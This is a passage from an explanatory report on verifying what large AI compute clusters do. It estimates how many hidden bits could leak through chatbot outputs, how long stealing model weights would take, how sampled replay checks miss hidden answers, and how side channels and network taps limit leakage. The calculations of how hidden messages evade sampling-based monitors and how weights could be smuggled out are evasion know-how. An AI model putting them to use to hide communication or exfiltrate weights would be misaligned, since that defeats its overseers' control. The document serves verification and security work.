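If a small service generates 10⁹ tokens a day and each token can carry 0.1 unexplained bits, hidden work could send out 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 MB, a day. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 80,000 days, or about 219 years.

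At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, however, six GPUs could run this service. The limit applies to each token, so a data centre that sends out more legitimate text can also send out more hidden information. The table compares the small service with larger ones at full load.

| Result to send out | 10⁹ tokens a day | 4,000 GPUs | 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 1 TB | 80,000 days | 116 days | 2.3 days |
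| Add-on to a known model, 100 MB | 8 days | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Research note of 2,000 words, 12 kB | 83 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Almost at once |

The last column uses the worst case in Cankaya and colleagues' paper, in which 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second. They conclude that messages hidden in answers are by far the largest remaining channel, and they rely on better replay to close it.

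**Stolen weights.** The limit works best against weight theft, because weights are large and hard to compress. Rinberg and colleagues note that a theft lasting days or weeks gives security staff time to react, and one lasting years may yield a model no longer worth having. For the chatbot company with 4,000 GPUs, a theft would take 116 days, which is useful protection but may not be enough. At 0.02 bits per token, it would take 580 days. For the largest clusters, the verifier needs something close to exact replay.

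The limit makes it hard for a prover to secretly train a model jointly with machines outside the cluster, but it does not stop secret training within the cluster. At the chatbot company's rate of 8.6 GB a day, sending the 812 GB of gradients from one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 94 days. Even if the prover shared results only once every hundred steps and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take almost a day.

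A model trained entirely on the cluster can stay there. The prover can't openly serve it to customers, because replay with the declared model would not reproduce its answers. But the prover could use it for secret work and send out only the results. Regular memory wipes would make this harder. If the prover had to save the model outside before a daily wipe, 8.6 GB would hold only about 1% of Llama's weights.

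**Hidden research.** Sending an arbitrary token takes about 17 bits, so the prover could send one hidden token for every 170 declared ones, or more with compression. Even the small service could send out some 20,000 hidden answers of 300 tokens a day. More importantly, the limit restricts the length of an answer, not the computation behind it. A hidden team of AI agents could spend a month on experiments and report the outcome on one page. Even the 1,000 bits a day from faked hardware failures could carry the results of 1,000 yes-or-no experiments.

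Better replay would not fully solve this, because verifiers check only a sample of answers. Cankaya's bit-exact method could reduce the unexplained information in a checked answer almost to zero. But the chatbot company could produce 2.3 billion answers of 300 tokens a day, and if the verifier checked 3,200 of them, each would have about a 1 in 700,000 chance of being checked. A prover that filled whole answers with hidden data would need about 1.6 billion answers to move a terabyte. Even if it spread them over a year, the verifier would check about 2,000 of them. A 12 kB research note would need only 19 answers, and the verifier would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of checking any of them.

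Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier probably cannot block the last few bits, and that the main remaining risk is a hidden job that sends out a very short message. They propose combining the gateway with checks on how the cluster uses its computing capacity.

### Ways around the cables

The gateway covers only the cables that pass through it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys other ways for data to leave, including radio waves, sound, power cables, hidden optical fibres and even the cooling water. A standard formula, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, limits what any of these can carry:

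C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A verifier can reduce S by enclosing the racks in metal and increase N by broadcasting its own noise inside. Limiting a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. The survey cites tests in which existing high-security enclosures weakened radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

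Sensors and surprise inspections add further protection. A prover that wants to appear compliant fails if inspectors find a single hidden transmitter, whereas a thief who breaks into a data centre may need to succeed only once. MIRI estimates that the parts for such defences would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from a three-week study of published research, and nobody has tested the defences together.

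The survey's target is to limit hidden traffic to a few thousand bits a second, because blocking all of it would be much more expensive. At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers would take over three years. But the same rate allows 54 MB a day, which is more than four times what the small service could hide in its answers and more than enough for research notes.

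### Taps between accelerators

Taps inside the data centre could detect some hidden work while it runs. When a training run spreads over many servers, its gradients cross the backend network that links the GPUs. In Scher and Thiergart's figures, this traffic is about 1.5 million times their high estimate for chatbot text. If taps hashed this traffic, the prover would have to explain it with a declared job. A hidden run could then fail a challenge even if it sent nothing out of the data centre.

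These taps would be harder to install. MIRI's overview notes that backend links carry far more data and that delays on them slow the GPUs down, so a gateway that holds and rewrites packets would hurt performance. The traffic also consists of tables of numbers, which mean little without a record of the job that produced them. MIRI suggests using passive optical splitters and recording only random samples. Engineers still have to show that these splitters work reliably at the speed of modern backend links.

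For inference, a verifier could avoid monitoring the backend network by treating each pod of a few hundred accelerators as a separate unit. The accelerators in a pod could exchange data freely, while taps recorded the prompts, answers and files entering and leaving it. For declared training, the unit would have to cover the whole run, or the taps would have to record both the gradients and the checkpoints.

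*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that work is compartmentalised, meaning that a verifier can reproduce each output from a fixed starting point with a small amount of new input and computation. Inference meets this condition because a chatbot's answer needs only the approved weights and the conversation. A frontier training run could not pass as many small, separate jobs, because the resulting model depends on all the data and computation used to train it. The protocols are meant to check this without revealing the developer's secrets.

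Taps between pods would still miss a hidden job that fits inside a single pod, as many research experiments do. They would capture only the short message that reported the result.
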